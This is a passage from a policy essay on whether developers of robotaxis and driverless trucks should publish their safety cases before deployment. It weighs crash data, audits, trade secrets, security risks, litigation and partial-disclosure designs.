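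In July 2026 Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" could exclude many incidents. Even if it covered every crash with an injury, the record would not be very impressive, because an average human driver would have about a 29 per cent chance of driving that far without an injury crash, based on Waymo's benchmark for Austin of 3.25 such crashes per million miles.

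Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report, published on 22 October 2026, was stronger evidence. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a brief in Chinese written by an AI model, puts the total distance driven at 4.99 million kilometres (about 3.1 million miles). The fleet injured nobody, hit no pedestrians or cyclists and had no airbag deployments. Tesla calculated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments over the same distance.

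Tesla counted no injury crashes, while its benchmark implies that human drivers would have had nine. If the benchmark is fair and the count complete, Tesla's true rate is probably less than a third of the human rate. The airbag result is less conclusive because it only rules out rates above about three-quarters of the human rate. As with Zoox, about three million miles is far too few to learn much about deaths.

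Tesla now issues these reports every week, much sooner than Waymo's quarterly data, as Lambert noted. But its totals can be hard to interpret. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari couldn't tell whether that included supervised driving. To add 6.9 million miles since 18 October, the fleet would have had to average about 1.1 million a week, roughly twice its best week as of late October. This is possible because the fleet is growing quickly, but including supervised miles would also explain the jump.

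Critics have also questioned Tesla's safety figures for its driver-assistance system. Senator Markey's office warned that they may miss some of the worst crashes, because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. A robotaxi operator should notice when one of its cars stops reporting, but the warning is a good reason to compare company figures with the federal reports. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) made that comparison and found that robotaxi crashes had risen faster than mileage.

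Tesla plans to start running its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Miami on 10 December 2026. Tesla has not published its reasons for thinking the vehicle is ready for Miami's streets, though people there can look up how its robotaxis have performed elsewhere.

### Outside audits

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited both Aurora and Waymo. Aurora commissioned its audit in June 2024, before launch. Over two months, the auditors reviewed documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. They compared Aurora's safety management system with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group whose best practices California also used. According to Aurora, the auditors found that the system went "above and beyond industry guidance". The audit could support the part of the safety case about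 how the company manages safety, but it didn't establish whether the trucks drive safely.

Waymo's audits came after its launch. In December 2024 Waymo (2024) announced a review of its programme for working with emergency crews. In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced audits, which had taken several months, of its remote assistance and its safety case programme. According to EVMagz, the auditors found that the safety case programme met ISO 15026-2 and the consortium's best practice for assessing safety cases. ISO 15026-2 covers the structure and contents of an assurance case, not how safe a vehicle has to be, so a safety case could meet it and still rest on a weak test.

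In October 2024 Gatik, which makes self-driving delivery trucks, commissioned an outside audit of its safety case for removing human drivers. Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024) reported that Gatik would make the findings public. If Gatik included the auditors' criticisms, it would disclose more than Aurora and Waymo did in their announcements, but it isn't clear whether Gatik has published anything. It also isn't clear whether anyone outside Aurora or Waymo can read TÜV SÜD's full reports.

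Without the full reports, the public knows that the auditors were satisfied but not what they checked, what they left out or what they asked the company to change. The Nimrod's safety case also had the approval of an independent adviser, who hadn't read the reports. TÜV SÜD may have been much more careful, and interviews with randomly chosen employees are a good sign. A list of its findings, with the company's response to each, would let readers judge.

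### The public record

| Document | Kind | Before or after driverless launch | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2017 | Safety report | Before the Phoenix service | A general account of design and testing | A structured argument with its evidence |
| Uber, July 2019 | Safety case framework | Before; Uber used safety drivers | Linked safety goals | Evidence that Uber had met them |
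| Waymo, 2020 | Closest to a framework | Before the Phoenix service, according to Waymo | Principles, methods and governance | The full readiness criteria |
| Aurora, August 2021 | Safety case framework | Before | The top four levels of claims | Evidence |
| Waymo, March 2023 | Safety case framework | After Phoenix | How to build a safety case and justify its criteria | Thresholds and the full safety case |
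| Aurora, March 2025 | Safety report, close to an abridged safety case | Before | Route, operating limits, methods and one simulation result | Launch threshold, accepted risks and evidence for each claim |
| Aurora, 2025 | Full safety case | Before | The completed argument | Not public; Aurora shared it with agencies |
| Waymo, June 2025 | Safety case framework | After Phoenix, before some later cities | Twelve criteria and who decides | Numerical targets and results for each release |
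| Zoox, August 2026 | Safety case framework | After free rides began; same week as paid rides | Methods and the sources of its human benchmark | Target and present result |
| Waymo, updated quarterly | Outcome data | After | Crashes, mileage and human benchmarks | Predictions made before launch |
| Tesla, weekly since October 2026 | Outcome data | After | Mileage, injuries and airbag crashes | The argument for launching |

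PlusAI's readiness percentage doesn't fit any of these categories. It is a progress report on a safety case that the public can't read.

### What companies choose to publish

These companies mostly described their methods before launch and published numbers later. Aurora's 29 simulated crashes are the main exception. Crash records are only available once the fleet is on the road, but thresholds, test results and predicted crash rates exist before launch. Zoox's rules require a target and an estimate before it can clear a vehicle, and Waymo's board approves its targets before each review starts. Either company could publish those figures on launch day.

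Companies also tend to publish when it suits them. Uber published after a death and a long shutdown, Aurora when it wanted customers and officials to accept its trucks, and Zoox when it began charging fares. The documents may still be accurate, but a company that chooses its own date can wait until it has fixed an embarrassing problem. Tesla fits this pattern less clearly, because it released its crash descriptions in May 2026, five months before it had a favourable safety report to publish.

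Companies seem to compete on openness. Aurora, Waymo and Gatik have each announced a disclosure or audit as an industry first, and Waymo's twelve criteria are far more useful than its 2017 report. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes on its website, hopes that other developers will follow Waymo in publishing crash data. Tesla's weekly reports suggest that it has felt some pressure to do so.

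In theory, the company with the best evidence would publish it to stand out, the next best would follow, and eventually people would take silence as a sign of a weak safety case. Competition has so far led companies to publish crash data, but not the evidence behind their decisions to launch. Publishing that evidence may do a company more harm than good, or companies may doubt that customers could tell good evidence from bad. As long as none of them publishes it, people may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one before launch.

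Each company also chooses its own measures. Waymo reports injury crashes per million miles, Zoox describes miles per collision without giving the number, and PlusAI reports the percentage of its safety case that is ready. Someone in San Francisco choosing between Waymo and Zoox could compare their methods in detail, but couldn't find out what crash rate either company had predicted before deploying its cars.

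## What would the public gain from publication before deployment?

Publication before deployment would give people the developer's reasons for believing the vehicle is safe while objections could still affect deployment. Supporters think that people who share the road have a right to those reasons and that outsiders would find mistakes. They also think a public record would stop companies from revising their claims after a crash, and that developers and cities could learn from each other's documents. But few of them ask developers to publish a full safety case. Some mainly want regulators to see it, and others want different information.

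### Who is asking for what

Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, has argued for openness since at least 2019. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) suggested that a safety case for the human supervision of road tests could make safety more transparent. In July 2023, Koopman told a House subcommittee that safety only happens with transparency and accountability (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). He wanted companies to report injuries, traffic violations, hard braking and stops that block a lane for more than a minute, with the miles and hours needed to calculate rates. He also wanted strict limits on redaction, with a "presumption of transparency", and self-certified conformance to industry standards, including UL 4600. None of this would make a safety case public, since a developer can conform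 to UL 4600 and keep its safety case private.

In his slides, Koopman describes a safety case as a "transparent argument based on evidence" and wants stakeholders involved in both the launch criteria and the decision to launch (Koopman, 2023). He also lists "stating release criteria in advance" among the ways to increase trust (Koopman, 2024). A company could state its criteria in a few pages without publishing any test results.

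The Center for Auto Safety, an American consumer group, has objected to secrecy most directly. In January 2026 its executive director, Brooks (2026), told a House subcommittee that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would let manufacturers keep their safety cases to themselves, "hidden from the public", and that federal officials would see one only after a formal demand or during a crash investigation. He compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers write and grade themselves and "never have to turn in". Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the draft did require submission to NHTSA, so people evidently read it differently. Brooks asked for mandatory standards, data collection and independent review, all of which a regulator could have without safety cases being made public.

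Three months earlier, the Center for Auto Safety had released its *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), a list of 34 questions for regulators and the public. The questions include whether the safety case has passed an independent audit and whether the company has disclosed the significant risks it hasn't mitigated.

The UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation made the clearest request for public release, in *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022). It recommended that the authority receive a safety case report containing the argument and summaries of the evidence, and that the public get an accessible summary of that report, including what the vehicle can and can't do.

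| Source | What the public would see | What regulators would see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman's testimony | Incident reports with little redacted | Incident data and certification to industry standards | Mostly during testing and operation |
| Koopman's 2024 slides | Release criteria | Not specified | Before launch |
| Brooks | Notice of deployment and details of crashes | Safety cases, incident data and independent reviews | Before and after launch |
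| UK government | A summary of the safety case report, and the principles that govern the vehicle's behaviour | The safety case report | The report before authorisation, the public documents once it is granted |
| Wagner and Carlan | A template, and possibly each updated safety case | A coherent account of residual risk | After each safety-relevant change |

### People who never agreed to the risk

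Unlike a robotaxi's passenger, a cyclist next to it has no say in being there with it. Companies have tested and deployed robotaxis "without residents' explicit consent", according to Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023), and Brooks spoke of victims of an experiment "for which they did not volunteer". On this view, a company that puts people at risk without asking them owes them at least an explanation of why it considers the risk acceptable. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), the law professor told the Senate that a trustworthy company is open about what it does and gives people credible reasons for thinking it reasonably safe.

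The top-level claim in a safety case is usually that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The Center for Auto Safety argues that the remaining risks are ones the developer finds reasonable, and that other people might disagree. The group wants those risks "disclosed and understood" before anyone decides that the vehicle is safe enough for public use.

Some of these disagreements would be about values, which people can judge without an engineering degree. The UK government report proposes a "Safe and Ethical Operating Concept", a ranked set of rules for the vehicle's behaviour. In one of its examples, avoiding a collision takes priority over passengers' comfort. In another, the vehicle may leave the road if this avoids a collision and reduces the overall risk. Someone who walks to school along a road where these vehicles drive might want to know how the developer weighs the people on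 the pavement against the people in the car. Test results can't settle that question, and an engineer's opinion doesn't obviously count for more than a parent's.

However, publication gives people reasons without getting their consent, since a pedestrian who finds the summary unconvincing still has to cross the road. Human drivers don't have to publish their reasons for thinking they are safe either, because a licensing authority decides on everyone's behalf. If a competent regulator has examined the whole safety case, the public has arguably received what it is owed. This argument is fairly strong in the EU, where officials can inspect the confidential analysis, but weak in most of the United States, where no official has to read the safety case before launch. Even a good regulator is easier to hold to account if people know which argument it accepted.

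Consent also means more if people can act on what they read. Smith would advise a community not to ban automated vehicles, since he finds ordinary driving far more frightening, but he wants communities to keep the power to ban them. A city could use a published safety case to decide whether to restrict a service, but without the power to impose restrictions it could only complain.

### Mistakes that outsiders could catch

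San Francisco's blackout is probably the best evidence that outsiders can foresee hazards. In December 2024 a federal advisory committee warned that driverless vehicles might fail at junctions with dead traffic signals, and might stop in dangerous places when an outage slowed contact with remote staff. A year later, during the blackout, many of Waymo's cars got stuck at dead signals. Smith (2026), who had been the committee's vice-chair, writes in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that Waymo had designed for individual signal failures but hadn't considered somewhat wider outages.

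The warning came a year before the gridlock but didn't prevent it. A published safety case might have made the warning harder to overlook, because a reader could have pointed to the exact assumption the committee had questioned. Waymo or a regulator would still have had to act on the warning.

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, Smith assumed that every developer would redesign its vehicles to detect someone underneath. Waymo's cars then killed a cat and later a dog, in circumstances that suggested to him that he had been wrong. A public list of each developer's hazards and safeguards would have let him check his assumption before the animals died.

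A regulator could look for mistakes privately, and its reviewers could see the test reports that an abridged safety case leaves out. Smith wants the federal agencies to hire "hackers in the broad and best sense", people who question assumptions and notice what's missing. A few of them with full access might well find more mistakes than a thousand members of the public with a summary. The public might not volunteer, since a careful review can take months, as the review of DeepMind's safety case did.

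The public includes people with knowledge that a reviewer may lack. Smith points out that firefighters often wear bulky gloves that can stop them from using a phone, and that the noise of an emergency can drown out a remote worker speaking through the car's loudspeaker. A software expert could easily approve a plan that relies on both the phone and the loudspeaker, while a firefighter would probably object after reading two pages about it.

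### A record from before the crash

A dated, published safety case would make it harder for a company to change its standard after seeing the results. Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, Koopman asked in *Tesla robotaxi deployment in Austin* what its "go/no-go criteria" for release were. If a company never states its criteria, outsiders can't tell whether it met them or lowered them just before launch. Koopman raises a similar concern about assessors in *Independence and Safety*, asking whether they write down their opinion or give it verbally "to avoid a paper trail", and whether a negative opinion can stop a release.

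Publishing a safety case before deployment would let the public compare a fleet's crashes with the developer's own prediction. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer predicts 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, and its fleet has 10 in the first five million miles. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 per million, human drivers would have had about 19, so the company can truthfully announce a 47 per cent reduction. But it had predicted four, and if that prediction had been right, the chance of 10 or more would have been less than 1 per cent. The cars appear to be safer than human drivers, yet something is wrong with the argument that justified launching them. Without the prediction, the public would not be able to detect that problem from the crash data, and the company may be about to use the same argument in another city.

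A confidential copy held by a regulator would also establish the safety case's date, and a court could order its release after a crash. If the regulator has a copy, that provides much of the benefit of publication. Publication would also let a journalist or an injured person compare the prediction with the outcome without a lawsuit. Smith describes how Tesla insisted for years that it didn't have key data about a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car. A safety case wouldn't have contained those data, but the episode shows why people might not want to depend on a company to produce records after a fatal crash.

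### Hazards that every developer faces

Some people in the industry think companies shouldn't compete on safety. The president of nuTonomy, a self-driving developer, argued that any crash hurts every company in the industry. Wagner and Carlan released their template because they also oppose competing on safety. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes the company's framework for acceptance criteria as a concept that "any developer can implement".

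A company loses much less by sharing a method than by sharing what it has learned on the road. *Nutonomy President says "let's not compete on safety"*, a blog post about the president's remarks, points out that Waymo had less reason to share its scenarios and real-world data because it had more of them than all its rivals together. That the company with the most data to share has the least incentive to do so is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

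The UK government report is more cautious about ending competition. American crash investigators have encouraged airlines to treat "anybody's accident" as "everybody's accident", and sharing lessons has made flying safer. But the Boeing 737 Max crashes showed that a close relationship between a regulator and an industry can lead to complacency. Star ratings from crash tests have encouraged carmakers to exceed the legal minimum, though the improvements often benefit people inside the car more than pedestrians. The report favours shared safety data and some competition, which seems sensible. Developers could all learn that smoke can hide a fire scene and still compete on how well their cars detect the scene.

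This argument supports publishing hazards and methods more than whole safety cases. Developers could even exchange the hazards and methods privately. The British report describes a platform on which Airbus, Rolls-Royce and others share aircraft design data while controlling who sees what. A similar arrangement would give the public safer vehicles but no information, and it might not help a new developer outside the group.

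### Comparing companies

Cities, insurers and researchers would like to know which developers are safest. When an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which companies were making roads safer, she said she didn't know, "because they're not telling us what's happening with their fleets", as EVMagz reported. Her complaint may be right even though Waymo has good figures to show and would benefit if everyone had to publish. Wagner and Carlan hope that safety cases will help insurers rate the risk of a fleet.

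Publication alone wouldn't make safety cases comparable, because each one is specific to a vehicle and its setting, as Axios notes, and companies choose their own measures.

*Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026), written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes comparing companies by outcomes instead. A public dashboard, updated quarterly, would show incidents per million miles by road type and conditions, while regulators and approved researchers would see the detailed records. This would greatly improve on the present patchwork, in which Texas police can tick a box on a crash form to show that an autonomous vehicle was involved but don't have to record how the system performed.

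Once fleets have driven far enough, such a dashboard would probably be more useful than any collection of safety cases, but it would reveal little about a newcomer. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, a new robotaxi exactly as dangerous as a human would still have about a 69 per cent chance of driving its first 100,000 miles without an injury crash. A city choosing between two new companies would need their predictions, calculated in the same way, and the evidence behind them.

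### Does disclosure build trust?

The surveys that companies and their critics cite don't test their shared claim that openness builds trust. Fung and colleagues cite a 2025 American Automobile Association survey in which 13 per cent of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it and 61 per cent said they would be afraid. They blame this partly on a lack of accessible data. They also note that most Americans have never ridden in or even seen an autonomous vehicle, which could explain the fear just as well.

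The UK government report cites a survey of 4,860 people in Britain in which 68 per cent preferred requiring companies to publish the full details of how their AI systems work, while 12 per cent preferred letting companies keep those details private. In the same survey, 91 per cent agreed that companies must be able to explain their vehicles' actions, and 58 per cent would be uncomfortable using one. People clearly want openness about how the AI works, but the question did not cover safety cases, and people who want a company to publish something may not trust it more afterwards.

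Neither survey compared people who had read a safety case with people who hadn't. A better test would randomly assign people to read either an abridged safety case or a company brochure, then measure their trust before and after they see a news report of a crash. Researchers should include a bad safety case as well as a good one. If the good and bad cases increased trust equally, publication would be working as advertising and wouldn't benefit the public, who gain only if their trust goes to the companies that deserve it.

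Koopman's own slides give reasons to doubt that publishing safety cases would increase public trust. Koopman (2023) told San Francisco officials that "Safety & Trust come from transparency", but a year later Koopman (2024) wrote that public acceptance is "weakly linked to engineering analysis" and that stories matter more than statistics. Both could be true if openness about failures matters most. To increase trust, he also suggests being more open about incidents and corrective actions, and accepting a fair share of responsibility for harm. A long argument about detection ranges would do little to reassure someone who has just watched a video of a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

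Aviation suggests that public trust can come from certification, without passengers having to study the aircraft. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how aircraft makers in the 1920s asked for federal safety standards because people wouldn't buy tickets if they associated flying with death. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, which led to licensed pilots and certified aircraft, and the accident rate in the 1930s fell to around a tenth of the previous decade's. If robotaxis follow the same path, publication would build trust mainly indirectly, by letting experts and journalists check whether certification is justified.

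### Before launch or after it

Publication before launch can protect the first people a fault would hurt. Suppose a missing safeguard would lead to one injury every 500,000 miles, and a fleet of 100 cars drives five million miles a year. If the company needs three similar injuries to recognise the pattern, that will take about four months. A reader who noticed the gap before launch could prevent all three injuries.

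Smith thinks it is possible to evaluate how a vehicle performed after a crash, if the data are available and credible, but much harder to establish its safety before launch. An outsider who says before launch that the predicted crash rate is too optimistic may be right, but the company can disagree, and nobody has the data to settle the dispute. People who read the safety case before launch are therefore most useful for finding missing hazards and bad reasoning. Estimates are easier to check later, if somebody recorded them before launch.

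Publication also has to leave people time to respond. A company that published on the morning of its launch would satisfy a rule requiring publication "before deployment", but readers would have no chance to change anything. Under the British proposal, a company would publish its operating concept and a summary of the authorised safety case once it had authorisation. The report also proposed keeping a safety driver on board until then, so people would have the summary before the cars drove alone, but too late to influence the authorisation. They could still raise a problem when the operator applied for its own licence.

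The same problem arises with every major update. In his written answers, Smith asked whether the SELF DRIVE Act's safety case would describe a vehicle only when it was new, and how the system would work after one year or ten. People who had read the safety case at launch would need to see the revised one before the update reached the cars.

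## What harm could publication do, and can partial disclosure avoid it?

The driverless vehicle industry is willing to write safety cases but much less willing to publish them. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) spoke for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, and asked the Senate to require safety cases for commercial systems. Manufacturers would provide them "upon request", presumably to NHTSA. The association also favours publishing "safety evaluation reports" and talking to communities before the vehicles arrive, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the safety case itself the public should see.

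### Trade secrets

A safety case contains much of what a company has learned from years of driving, such as which situations its cars handled badly and how its engineers test for them. A rival that read it could skip some of that work. If every company expected this, they might spend less on finding hazards.

Waymo made a similar argument in court. In October 2021 the California DMV told the company that somebody had requested its application to deploy driverless cars. GovTech reported that Waymo blacked out large parts, including some of the DMV's own questions. The requester objected, and the DMV said it would release everything unless a court stopped it, so Waymo sued. According to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order to Show Cause Re* (2022), Waymo said the hidden passages described how its cars carry out basic driving tasks and interact with support staff.

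In a tentative ruling, the judge granted Waymo a preliminary injunction and rated its chance of winning as "very high". But the DMV didn't oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared, so nobody argued for disclosure and the judge had no evidence that secrecy would harm anyone. Gizmodo (2022) objected that some of the hidden passages concerned possible injuries. It's much less obvious that the ways a car might hurt someone should be a trade secret, even if its method of planning a left turn could well be one.

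Disclosure can harm a company if rivals copy its methods or customers learn that its product is worse. Tesla raised the second possibility when The Washington Post sued NHTSA for data on crashes involving driver-assistance systems. It told the court that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Such comparisons could reduce Tesla's sales, but buyers need them if companies are to compete on safety. Publishing a launch threshold, such as one injury crash per million miles, would give rivals almost no help in building a car that meets it.

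Some confidentiality claims cover everything a company submits. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One of the audit's 21 requests concerned a standard that calls for a foot-operated brake, which the Cybercab lacks. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported Tesla's one-sentence public reply, "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Tesla had made the same claim in 2025 about its answers on robotaxi safety in Texas. NHTSA told Shepardson of Reuters that federal law restricts its ability to release what companies label confidential.

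Secrecy can also prevent a regulator from explaining its own decision. In 2026, RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. RDW told Reuters that it had done "extensive testing" but wouldn't say how it measured safety, because the details were Tesla's commercial secrets. In *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) cite emails they obtained that show Tesla had pressed for this secrecy since late 2024. Experts in vehicle safety law told them that RDW was withholding far too much.

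A regulator can avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what it will publish. NHTSA planned to do this in AV STEP, the voluntary programme it proposed at the start of 2025. *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) lists the items the agency would make public and states that it would not assure their privacy. A company that disliked the list could choose not to apply, but under a compulsory permit it would have to accept the list or keep its vehicles off the road.

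### Help for attackers

A safety case includes ways the vehicle could be made to fail. Someone who learns from it that ten remote staff serve a whole city could estimate how many stranded cars would overwhelm them. Details of the software update process could be far more dangerous, because one attack might work on every car in the fleet.

Attackers can learn a lot without a published safety case, though. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency and Evaluation Program* (2025), a response to NHTSA from the carmakers' trade association, argues that the type, number and location of a vehicle's sensors are proprietary before launch. Anyone can photograph most of the sensors after launch.

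Security engineers generally don't rely on attackers not knowing the design, but they keep a specific flaw secret until someone has fixed it. Developers could similarly publish that specialists tried to take over the remote link, while withholding the methods that worked.

This is harder when the flaw is in how the car detects objects. Suppose the software fails to detect people wearing a certain reflective jacket, and retraining it will take six months. An attacker could exploit the flaw, but road workers urgently need to know about it. If the developer can neither fix such a hazard nor safely disclose it, that is probably a reason to delay the launch or keep the cars away from roadworks.

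### Lawsuits and candour

A good safety case records doubts about the car's safety. In the earlier pedestrian example, the car would still hit someone who emerged 4 metres ahead, and the developer had to count that collision in the residual risk. If such a crash happened, the injured person's lawyer could read that part of the safety case to a jury as proof that the company knew of the danger. Engineers who expect this may raise doubts in conversation instead of writing them down.

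Their fear has some basis. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, gave descriptions of car accident cases to several hundred people eligible for jury service. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he found that they didn't reward companies for having analysed the risk and tended to punish them for it.

A court can order a company to hand over even a confidential safety case, so engineers already have reason to be careful about what they write in one. Publication would give them more reason, because people could read the document before deciding whether to sue. But it might also help some defendants. A company that identified a hazard, explained its safeguards and invited comments looks more responsible than one whose internal emails mention a danger that its safety case omits.

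Lawmakers could stop lawyers from using a published list of doubts to prove fault, while leaving the company liable for the crash itself. American law already has a similar rule, which bars parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages. Such protection would make it safer for a company to disclose a doubt than to hide it, but it would also deprive injured people of useful evidence. The loss of candour seems a more serious problem than the loss of trade secrets, because trade secrets can be visibly redacted, whereas readers can't tell when a company has left a doubt out.

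### Too polished, too long

If companies had to publish safety cases, they might write an attractive version for the public and base their decisions on another, because people other than engineers will want to edit a document once it affects sales. Some of the voluntary self-assessments that the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants developers to keep using to inform the public already read like marketing brochures. If companies did keep two versions of a safety case, outsiders would spend months looking for flaws in the one the company didn't use.

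A regulator could make this harder by prescribing the headings, including one for accepted risks and one for claims that are still open. A list of 33 open claims is difficult to present as reassuring. An assessor who had read both the full and public versions could also certify that the public one left out no important weakness.

Even an honest safety case can be too long to read in a reasonable time. A hypothetical case with 500 claims, each supported by four 20-page reports, would have 40,000 pages of reports. At 40 pages an hour, reading them would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

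Regulators would also struggle with this. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), which the engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners prepared for Britain's Department for Transport, concludes that full safety cases "may be impractical to scrutinise". It recommends giving the regulator two shorter reports, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about the service. Even staff in safety-critical jobs would not be expected to read and remember the operator's whole safety case.

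Carmakers have used this difficulty to argue against collecting so much information. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) warned that extra data could make a real safety concern harder to spot, and questioned whether the DMV could assess safety cases without more specialist staff. Five months later, the Alliance told NHTSA that it was also concerned about the ability of independent assessors, and asked the agency to let companies certify their own safety cases. If neither regulators nor independent assessors can assess a safety case, only the company that wants to launch is left to judge it. Shorter documents and better-staffed regulators would be a more sensible remedy.

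The public also doesn't have to read the whole safety case. A wheelchair user could look up the few claims about wheelchair users, and a fire chief could check what the car does around fire hoses. They would need an index and some context. The association is right that raw figures can mislead without a comparison with ordinary cars, but a developer can easily publish one alongside them.

### The cost of waiting

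More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and Farrah argues that autonomous vehicles can reduce that number. He cites a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which estimated that replacing 1.3 per cent of California's drivers could have prevented 411 deaths from 2020 to 2022, and replacing 13 per cent could have prevented 1,342. Replacing ten times as many drivers would save only about three times as many lives, so the estimates are presumably based on replacing the most dangerous drivers first. A robotaxi company can't choose its customers that way, although it may attract people who have been drinking.

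If driverless vehicles save lives, any rule that delays them will lead to some deaths. A fleet that drives five million miles a year covers about 410,000 miles in 30 days. If its cars matched Waymo's record, with about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, a 30-day wait would lead to about 1.3 extra injury crashes. In the earlier example of a missing safeguard, a reader who found the gap before launch prevented three injuries. The wait would be worthwhile only if readers had at least a 42 per cent chance of finding such a gap, which seems optimistic.

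But this assumes that the new cars are as safe as Waymo's, which a new developer has yet to show, and that publication causes the delay. In California, a developer could publish its safety case at the start of the existing 30-day notice period without delaying deployment.

Arguments over redactions could take much longer. Waymo's dispute lasted four months from the DMV's notice to the judge's ruling. If the cars had to stay parked during such disputes, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit, especially for a small company running out of money. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also warned that the cost of reporting could leave companies less to spend on development. Farrah adds that delay would help China overtake the United States, but he proposes a national set of rules, which could include publication.

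### Why not just publish the crash data?

Crash data measure what people care about, and people can understand them without an engineering degree. A safety case can be persuasive and wrong, as the one for the Nimrod aircraft was. Farrah wants NHTSA to run a national repository of data on autonomous vehicle incidents, which would give the public and regulators timely information.

For a large fleet with stable software, crash data are probably more informative than a safety argument, but they are little help in judging a newcomer. HORIBA MIRA recommends judging the engineering before launch, then using crash data to check the assumptions behind the approval.

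Crash data can be secret too. Farrah wants "strict" protection for confidential business information in the repository, and Tesla has tried to keep crash data private. A company that offers outcome data instead of its safety case should at least be willing to release all of it.

### Between secrecy and full release

Most of these objections are to releasing everything. Several designs release less.

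| Design | What outsiders get | Objections it mainly answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public argument, private evidence | The claims, assumptions and reasoning, without the test reports | Trade secrets, length | Weak tests and unfavourable results |
| Redacted safety case | The full document with sensitive passages blacked out | Trade secrets, attackers | Anything in the blacked-out passages, sometimes even their subject |
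| Abridged safety case | A short account of the hazards and safeguards | Trade secrets, attackers, length | The details, and often the fact that something is missing |
| Supervised access | A few researchers read the full document under agreed conditions | Trade secrets, attackers, length, polish | The document itself, and perhaps the researchers' findings |
| Published verdict | An independent assessor's conclusion | Trade secrets, attackers, length | The reasons, unless the assessor publishes them |

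Two weaknesses in the pedestrian example show how the designs differ. The argument ignored pedestrians hidden by parked vans, and every dummy in the track tests stood in plain view. If the company published the argument but kept the evidence private, a reader could notice the first weakness without seeing any test results, but would have to trust the company's description of the tests.

A developer that keeps its test reports private could still publish a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The code would reveal nothing about the results, but a court could use it after a crash to check that nobody had rewritten the report. This check wouldn't show whether the original report was any good.

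A redacted safety case could expose both weaknesses or neither, depending on who redacts it. The company has an incentive to remove too much, and a busy regulator may not check. Labeling each redaction would help, for example "detection tests at night, three pages, trade secret". A reader could then challenge a particular redaction, which is impossible if even the question is missing, as in Waymo's application.

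An abridged safety case is much easier to read than a redacted one, but it doesn't show where material was removed. If it doesn't mention parked vans, for example, readers can't tell whether the developer overlooked them or the writer cut that paragraph to save space. HORIBA MIRA's public report is an eight-page abridgement of its advice to the government. The report is clear and useful, but readers can't tell which recommendations came with reservations in the full version.

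Supervised access is the best way to discover that a test's dummies were in plain view, because a researcher can read the test report. Trade secret law doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. In a letter to NHTSA about its driver-assistance system, Tesla wrote that sharing information with outside consultants under nondisclosure agreements doesn't make it less confidential. In another letter, Tesla claimed confidentiality for its "internal design, testing, and validation methodology", which is what a researcher would most want to examine. Tesla could presumably show it to researchers under the same kind of nondisclosure agreement.

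The conditions matter, though, because a company that picks the researchers can avoid its critics, and a strict nondisclosure agreement could stop a researcher from revealing a serious flaw. A better agreement would let researchers publish their conclusions after the company had removed specific secrets, and would set a deadline for removing them so that the company couldn't stall.

The United States has tried supervised access for the general public. In 1999 Congress restricted the release of worst-case accident scenarios for chemical plants because officials feared terrorists would search them online. People can still read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month in federal reading rooms, where they can take notes but not make copies. This protects against someone downloading the whole collection, but a person who works on weekdays and lives 200 miles from the nearest room might never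 use it.

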